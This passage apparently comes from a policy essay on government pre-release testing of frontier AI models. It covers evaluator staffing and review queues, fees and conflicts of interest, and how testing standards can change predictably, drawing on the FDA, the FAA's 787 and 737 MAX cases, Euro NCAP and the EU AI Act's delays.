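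With $10 million, the centre could employ about 28 people if it spent $3 million on computing and each employee cost $250,000 a year, including overheads. Three teams of six would leave ten people to write new tests, maintain the computers, deal with developers and run the office. These figures are invented, and the centre can borrow evaluators from other agencies, but it could not staff many more teams on this budget.

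The centre would also struggle to recruit. Khan observes that evaluating frontier models requires access to the models, the latest methods and the kind of talent developers employ, and that the government currently has none of these. The House proposal to give CAISI $100 million a year would increase its budget tenfold, but new evaluators would still need security clearances for classified work and time to learn the tests.

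The centre has no permanent head, and developers can't rely on an acting director's timetable if a successor may change it. Former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff have also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. Both could happen, in which case developers would get their results on time but have less reason to trust them.

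The NSA leads the cyber review under the executive order and has far greater resources than CAISI. The number of NSA staff who test AI models isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the agency could review several models at once.

### Seven models and three teams

Suppose a testing body has three teams, each team takes four weeks to review a model, and seven models arrive on the same day. Leading developers announced about that many models in September 2026.

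| Models | Review starts | Result | Within 30 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three | Day 0 | Day 28 | Yes |
| Next three | Day 28 | Day 56 | No |
| Last one | Day 56 | Day 84 | No |

Four of the seven models miss a 30-day limit, although every team works without a break and no review takes longer than planned. If the rules allow release when the limit expires, those four reach the public without a proper review. By day 30 the teams have spent only two days on three of them and have not started on the other.

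The body has enough staff for an average year. Three teams can complete 39 reviews in 52 weeks, so seven models a quarter would keep them busy less than three-quarters of the time. Reviews exceed the limit because the models arrive together. If the models arrived ten days apart, a team would always be free and every developer would have its result after 28 days.

Doubling the number of teams to six would bring six of the seven models within the limit. Cutting each review from four weeks to two, perhaps by running more tests at once, would do the same. With four-week reviews, meeting the limit for all seven models would take seven teams, which would have no reviews to do for more than two-thirds of the year. They could spend that time writing new tests and retesting released models, but a legislature would have to agree to fund the teams.

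### Fees and private evaluators

Fees would let a testing body's income grow with its workload. If developers submitted 28 models a year and paid $1 million for each, the body would collect $28 million, nearly three times CAISI's current budget. The fee would be a minor expense for a company that spends billions of dollars a year but might burden a start-up, so the law could waive or reduce it for small companies, as the FDA does for some first applications.

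According to Harvard Magazine, critics of the drug fees warned that they would make the FDA overly dependent on the companies it reviews. Dependence could be worse in AI because there are fewer companies. The FDA counted 157 original applications in the 2025 fiscal year, whereas Khan puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. If five labs paid equal shares, one that left a voluntary programme would take a fifth of the fees with it, and testers would know this when they wrote an unwelcome report. To limit this pressure, Congress could make the fee compulsory, charge the same whatever the result, and keep paying part of the budget itself.

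Companies that pay fees also want a say in the goals. All ten of the FDA's review goals concern how soon it decides rather than whether it decides correctly. Speed is easy to measure, so an agency that has to justify its fees every few years may focus on it too much. An AI testing body could also report how often it missed a dangerous ability that someone found later.

A government body that charges fees still needs permission to hire. NIST charges for each encryption review and still lost reviewers it needed. According to Lawlor, during the government shutdown in October 2025 the reviewers counted as essential and kept working, but the staff who handled the fees did not.

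Accredited private evaluators could add capacity faster than the government could hire. But the world has only a few dozen evaluation organisations, NPR reports, and many have ties to the companies they assess. Accenture has evaluators embedded at Anthropic while another part of its business promotes Anthropic's tools. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it uses their models for free and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses system safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

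Developers can also limit outside evaluators' access or do without their assessments, according to the Associated Press. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. An evaluator that wants to be hired again has reason to accept a short deadline and soften its criticism.

The US Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of its certification work. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a congressional investigation found that in some cases Boeing employees acting for the agency had not told it about safety concerns.

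Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator can reduce the conflict of interest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports a test of this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

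A government could do the same with AI evaluators. Developers would pay into a fund, and officials would assign each one an accredited evaluator who had the right expertise and had not recently worked for that developer. There are so few evaluators that in some fields nobody might meet both conditions. Testing a model is also harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, so a different result from a second evaluator would not necessarily mean the first had cheated.

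Khan suggests that the government may not need private evaluators. She argues that because there are about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. Her argument is strongest if the coverage rule stays narrow. If 40 models a year crossed the screening threshold, the government might want to use private evaluators for the short first test and keep its own teams for the full reviews.

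### Priority and earlier access

A testing body can also change the order of the queue. In the example, it could assign its three teams to the models that seem most dangerous first. If the rules allowed release once the time limit expired, the four models released without a proper review would be the ones that seemed safest. If the rules barred release, the developer of a harmless model might wait 84 days behind riskier ones.

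A short screening test would help both. If the body ran a two-day automated test on all seven models and cleared four, the three teams could finish the other reviews on day 30, with no time to spare.

The ranking would depend partly on developers' own test results, so developers would have a reason to distort them. A company could make its model look dangerous to get a quick answer, or harmless in the hope of getting through when the time limit expired. Officials could also move a favoured company up the queue. Publishing the ranking rule, and later the order in which the body took up the models, would make favouritism easier to spot.

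The government should be careful not to let companies buy a place in the testing queue. The FDA gives priority review vouchers to companies that develop drugs for certain neglected or rare diseases, and the companies can sell them. Some vouchers have sold for $100 million or more, though each shortens the FDA's target review time by only four months. A large AI developer would pay to go ahead of a start-up, and the order of testing would then depend on wealth instead of risk.

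Earlier access would spread the work out. If developers let testers examine partly trained versions, the teams could set up their tools and run their slowest tests before the rush. The FDA similarly meets with companies during drug development. It aims to hold the most urgent meetings within 30 days of a request and most of the others within 50 to 75 days. These meetings and other exchanges create a lot of work. In fiscal year 2024, the FDA counted 12,770 procedural tasks alongside 3,691 review decisions. An AI testing body that promised early advice would have to budget for that work.

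Early contact creates a conflict of interest. A team that spent three months helping a developer repair its safeguards would later have to judge whether its own advice had worked. It might also come to want the model to launch on time. The body could give the final review to a different team, but it has only three, so this would leave fewer available for other developers.

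## Changing the standards without surprising those tested

Testing bodies will have to change their standards often, because models improve quickly and may become dangerous in unforeseen ways. Aircraft and car safety bodies have a slower version of the same problem, and they revise published standards without catching most manufacturers unprepared. Some officials will still see the need for frequent changes as a reason to publish as little as possible, so that they can adapt without explaining each change.

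### How quickly a test goes out of date

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. It measures problem-solving rather than danger, but it shows how fast scores can rise. When the nonprofit ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the set-up ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models like for like, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

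If a government had set a threshold of 5% in March to identify the most capable models, no model would have reached it. By September the leading model scored more than twelve times the threshold, and the government would have needed a higher one to distinguish that model from weaker ones.

The scoring rule makes such jumps more likely. ARC Prize divides the number of actions a person takes by the number a model takes, then squares the result. A model that needs 50 actions where a person needs 10 gets 4% for that level, while one that needs 12 gets 69%. The first version of the test lasted much longer. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most models stayed below 20% on it for five years, until 2024. ARC Prize released the second version in March 2025 and the third a year later.

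The software around a test can also become outdated. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) disputed GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. OpenAI had rerun the model with software that kept its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize used both kinds of set-up when it tested Astra in September, and Astra scored 99.9% with the features OpenAI had designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. If a regime set a threshold of 80%, the same model would be above or below it depending on the set-up. Developers therefore need notice of changes to the set-up as well as to the threshold.

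A threshold tied to a particular harm should last longer than one meant to pick out the leading models. If the harm is an attack on a hospital's network, the government can keep the same threshold even when every new model exceeds it, at least until hospitals improve their defences. It would then have more models to review and might need harder tasks to tell them apart.

Published criteria can also miss a danger. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI systems speeding up their own development, two of the four risks at the centre of OpenAI's federal proposal. If the government could act only on published thresholds, it would have to ignore both risks until somebody worked out how to measure them.

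### Precise rules and broad standards

Legal scholars call a requirement a rule if officials set its content before people act, and a standard if they set it afterwards, when judging a case. "Drive no faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. In this sense, a published score that triggers a restriction is a rule, while a power to restrict models that pose "unacceptable cyber risk" is a standard.

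Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the work each requires. A rule takes more work to write because officials have to study the problem first. A standard takes more work to apply because everyone who wants to comply has to predict how officials will interpret it, and officials have to think through each case. The better choice therefore depends largely on how often similar cases come up. Officials who expect thousands of them should write a rule so that they study the problem only once, but a standard spares them that work if a case may never arise.

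In an invented example, a precise cyber threshold costs $12 million in research to set, and a broad standard costs $2 million. Each review then costs the testers and the developer a combined $1 million under the threshold and $1.5 million under the standard. The threshold costs $10 million more to set but saves $500,000 per review, so it recovers the extra cost after 20 reviews. At 28 models a year, that takes less than nine months. At five a year, it takes four years, and the threshold would probably be out of date long before then.

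Besides government reviewers, developers use the criteria to check partly trained models, and customers and investors use them to guess when a model will be released. Although frontier models are few and each differs from the last, which seems to favour broad standards, these other uses strengthen the case for a rule. Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards includes the effort people spend working out what the law requires.

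However unusual the model, testers always need a complete file, a working copy of the model and a date for the decision. A government can write precise rules for these requirements and keep a broad standard for dangers it doesn't yet understand. It can make that standard more predictable by publishing its decisions with reasons, as courts do, so that later developers can see how officials treated similar models.

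### How aircraft regulators handle a new design

Anthropic has proposed a testing regime for AI that Khan likens to the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA). The FAA publishes airworthiness standards for aircraft makers to design to, and some of them are broad. On a large aircraft, for example, any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance interprets as about once in a billion flight hours. The maker and the agency then agree on the means of compliance, meaning the tests, calculations and inspections the maker will use to show that it meets each standard.

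When a design has a new or unusual feature that the standards don't adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. These are extra requirements for that design, and the agency publishes them with its reasons. The lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787 went through this process:

1. Boeing applied for certification of the 787 in March 2003. The FAA's rules for aircraft batteries dated from the 1960s and 1970s and dealt with older types.
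2. The FAA decided that those rules were inadequate because lithium-ion batteries can overheat and catch fire in different ways. It published proposed special conditions in April 2007 and asked for comments. The Air Line Pilots Association responded.
3. In October 2007 the FAA published the final conditions. One required a design that would prevent any self-sustaining, uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure.
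4. Boeing used tests and a safety analysis to show that it met the conditions, and the FAA certified the aircraft in August 2011.

Boeing had the final battery requirements almost four years before the 787 was certified, and its competitors could read them too. Even so, two 787 batteries failed within ten days in January 2013, and one caught fire in a parked aircraft in Boston. Boeing had estimated that a battery cell would release hot gas or smoke about once in 10 million flight hours, but the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had not designed for the worst effects of a short circuit inside a cell, and that the FAA had missed the flaw. The published requirements covered this danger, but the FAA had accepted weak evidence that Boeing met them.

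The 787 also shows a drawback of protecting applicants from new requirements. In 2008, a few months after the FAA set its conditions, an industry committee published stricter tests for rechargeable lithium batteries. The FAA let Boeing keep to its agreed plan, so the aircraft entered service without having to pass the newer tests.

An AI testing body could write special conditions for a model with an unusual ability, such as running thousands of copies of itself that work together. It would have less time than the FAA, which took more than five months to finalize its proposed battery conditions. It would also have less warning, because a developer may not find out what its model can do until late in training, whereas a battery appears in the plans years before an aircraft flies. Special conditions would work best for features the developer chooses, such as giving a model control of laboratory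 equipment.

### What the 737 MAX does and does not teach

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. It relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines flights that crashed in 2018 and 2019, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

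During development, Boeing increased the distance MCAS could move the tail surface each time it activated from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the change. Some of the FAA's test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers did not.

Boeing had reason to play down how new MCAS was. According to notes from a 2013 company meeting, which congressional investigators later obtained, presenting it as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing employees therefore planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. A procedure for novel features depends on someone recognizing that a feature is new, and often only the applicant knows early enough. AI developers would have the same incentive to call a new ability an improvement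 to an old one, so testers would need to examine the model themselves, including after updates.

This case shows that an agency can have detailed public standards and still approve a dangerous product because nobody independent has checked the applicant's account of it. It isn't evidence that publishing airworthiness standards made the aircraft less safe. The FAA already had published requirements for analysing dangerous failures, and keeping them secret would not have told its engineers about the change to MCAS. The case also doesn't prove that delegating checks to a company's own employees, as the FAA did for much of its checking of Boeing, can never work. The agency had relied on private individuals and companies for decades before the crashes.

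### Car ratings that tighten on announced dates

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) rates the safety of new cars with up to five stars. Carmakers can still sell cars with low ratings, but they want the stars and plan their designs around them. In November 2022, Euro NCAP announced that a new rating scheme would begin in 2026 and that it would update its test protocols every three years (Euro NCAP, 2022). Its roadmap set the next changes for 2029 and 2032, according to Ellway, Sandner and colleagues in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*.

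Carmakers knew the general direction more than three years ahead but got the details much later. Version 10.0 of the overall rating protocol, which sets the star thresholds, is dated June 2025, about six months before the scheme began (Euro NCAP, 2025). The front page of Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025) gives its version number (2.1), its date (November 2025) and its implementation date (January 2026), so anyone can tell which text applies and from when.

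Euro NCAP's new scheme scores cars in four areas. The organisation told Autotouring, a Luxembourg motoring magazine, that it would phase in the five-star requirements for two of them.

| Area | Score for five stars, 2026 | 2027 | From 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe driving | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Crash avoidance | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Crash protection | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Post-crash safety | 80% | 80% | 80% |

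Euro NCAP also tries out some methods before they count towards the rating. In 2026 it began collecting results from computer simulations that use a detailed model of the human body. Ellway and colleagues explain that it will use this data to prepare the industry for scoring from 2029. An AI testing body could likewise run a new test on several models and tell each developer its result, but attach no consequence until the next version of the standards.

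The scheme also allows for chance variation. A car maker may predict the crash-test dummies' results, as a range or an exact value. If the official test comes close enough, Euro NCAP bases the rating on the prediction; otherwise it uses the measurement. Ellway and colleagues write that this avoids arguments over the natural scatter in crash tests. An AI developer could likewise submit a predicted score with its model. However, it might understate the score to stay below a danger threshold, so testers should use the measured score whenever the prediction would change the outcome.

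Three years' notice suits cars, which take years to design, but would be far too long for AI. AI testing bodies could still usefully copy Euro NCAP's practice of announcing the date of the next change before settling its content. A testing body could promise to revise its thresholds only on 1 January and 1 July, except in an emergency. A developer planning an August launch would then know in the spring to allow for a possible revision in July.

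### Europe sets dates before the standards are ready

An announced date helps only if the regulator can keep to it. The EU's AI Act set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk AI systems, which include systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. These are separate from the duties on general-purpose models, which the EU did not postpone. Companies needed technical standards to know how to comply in practice. The standards and official guidance came late, and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities, as the law firm CMS explains.

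The EU then changed the dates.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products already under EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment was signed on 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, so companies spent about eight months unsure whether to prepare for the August deadline.

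Companies that had prepared on time bore much of the cost, because they had paid staff and lawyers to meet duties whose technical details were unfinished, while competitors that had waited gained 16 months. Freshfields, another law firm, says much of the early work should still be useful because the underlying obligations have not changed. People whom these systems assess for jobs or loans also have to wait longer for the Act's protections. Companies now have some reason to doubt the next date, which makes it riskier to prepare early.

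The Commission originally proposed starting the duties a set time after it confirmed that the standards and other support were available, with a final date in case they never were. The EU chose fixed dates instead. A fixed date is easier to put in a calendar, but a date that depends on publication guarantees time to prepare. An AI testing body could combine the two by saying that a new threshold will apply on 1 July or 60 days after it publishes the test method, whichever is later.

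### A procedure for changing the standards

Each version of a testing standard should have a number and cover the criteria, thresholds, test method and set-up together. Otherwise a testing body could leave a threshold at 50% but make it much easier or harder to reach by changing the tools it gives the model. Some changes to a standard need more notice than others.

| Change | Notice before it applies | Consultation |
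|---|---|---|
| New secret tasks of the same kind and difficulty | None | None |
| Different tools, number of attempts or scoring | 60 days | 30 days for comments |
| New threshold or criterion | Four months from the first draft | 30 days for comments |
| Emergency change | None | Comments after it applies |

These periods are suggestions. Before replacing its secret tasks, the body should run the old and new sets on several released models and check that they give similar results. If the new tasks are much harder, the change also affects the threshold and needs a longer notice period.

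To introduce a new threshold, the body might publish a draft of version 4 on 1 March and take comments until 31 March. It would publish the final text on 1 May, with replies to the main objections, and apply it from 1 July. A developer that submits a complete file on 20 June would stay under version 3, even if its review ends in late July.

Such protection can tempt a developer to submit an unfinished model to keep the old rules. The FAA normally uses the standards in force when a maker applies for certification, but an application for a large aircraft is good for only five years. An AI regime could limit this protection to the submitted version of a model, and end it if the developer doesn't release that version within perhaps 90 days of the decision. The body could still run the new tests on that version for information, to catch any danger the old tests missed.

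#### Whether consultation is too slow

In the United States, agencies that make binding rules usually have to publish a proposal, consider comments and explain their decision. Khan writes that OpenAI's proposal omits this process. She argues that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with, which in AI is usually a developer. Open consultation guards against capture because others can see what the developer asked for and object. It also gives companies time to plan.

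Officials can reply that AI moves too fast for this, and an example in Khan's own analysis supports them. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government still had not settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report. If a new AI threshold took that long, the models it was written for would no longer be in use.

But that definition had to cover companies across many industries, and most changes to an AI test would be much narrower. The FAA finished its battery conditions in under six months, including consultation. When the public has already commented on similar special conditions, it sometimes applies new ones at once and takes comments afterwards. Four months is still a long time in AI, given how far the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose in six months. A body can save time by consulting once on a formula and then updating the number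 automatically. For instance, the formula could cover any model that scores above the fifth-best model released in the previous year. That would suit a threshold meant to follow the leading models, but not one tied to a fixed level of harm.

Even a fast consultation can favor the companies with the most at stake, because they can afford to send the longest and most expert comments. Publishing the comments makes this influence visible but doesn't remove it, so the body also needs enough expertise of its own to test the companies' claims.

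#### Emergency changes

Sometimes a body can't wait even a month. Testers might find a dangerous ability in a model that no criterion covers, or learn that developers have found a way to beat the current test. The body should then be able to change the standard immediately, in a written notice that gives its evidence and reasons. If part of the evidence is secret, the affected developers could receive it under confidentiality rules while the public gets a summary.

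An emergency change would have to apply to reviews already under way, since one of them may involve the model that prompted it. Along with the change, the developer should get a new decision date and a description of what would resolve the concern. When the FAA grounded US 787s in January 2013, it published its order and reasons, and said the aircraft could fly again once operators had made the batteries safe by a method it approved. United, the only US airline with 787s at the time, resumed passenger flights about four months later, after Boeing redesigned the battery installation.

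That order had no expiry date. An AI testing body's emergency criteria should have one, because officials who can act without consultation may prefer to keep doing so. An emergency criterion could lapse after 60 days if the body had not published a permanent version for comment, and after 180 days if that version had not taken effect. The body should not be able to renew the emergency criterion on the same evidence.

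Classified standards are harder to handle because outsiders can't comment on a threshold they can't see. The NSA Director both sets and applies the American threshold, a double role that the Federation of American Scientists criticises. This is a particular problem when standards change, since the Director could move the threshold between two reviews without either developer knowing. The NSA could at least publish a version number and effective date for its classified standard, and a general description of what had changed. Developers with clearance could comment on the full text, and an inspector general could check that the agency had applied the same version to every model reviewed in the same period.
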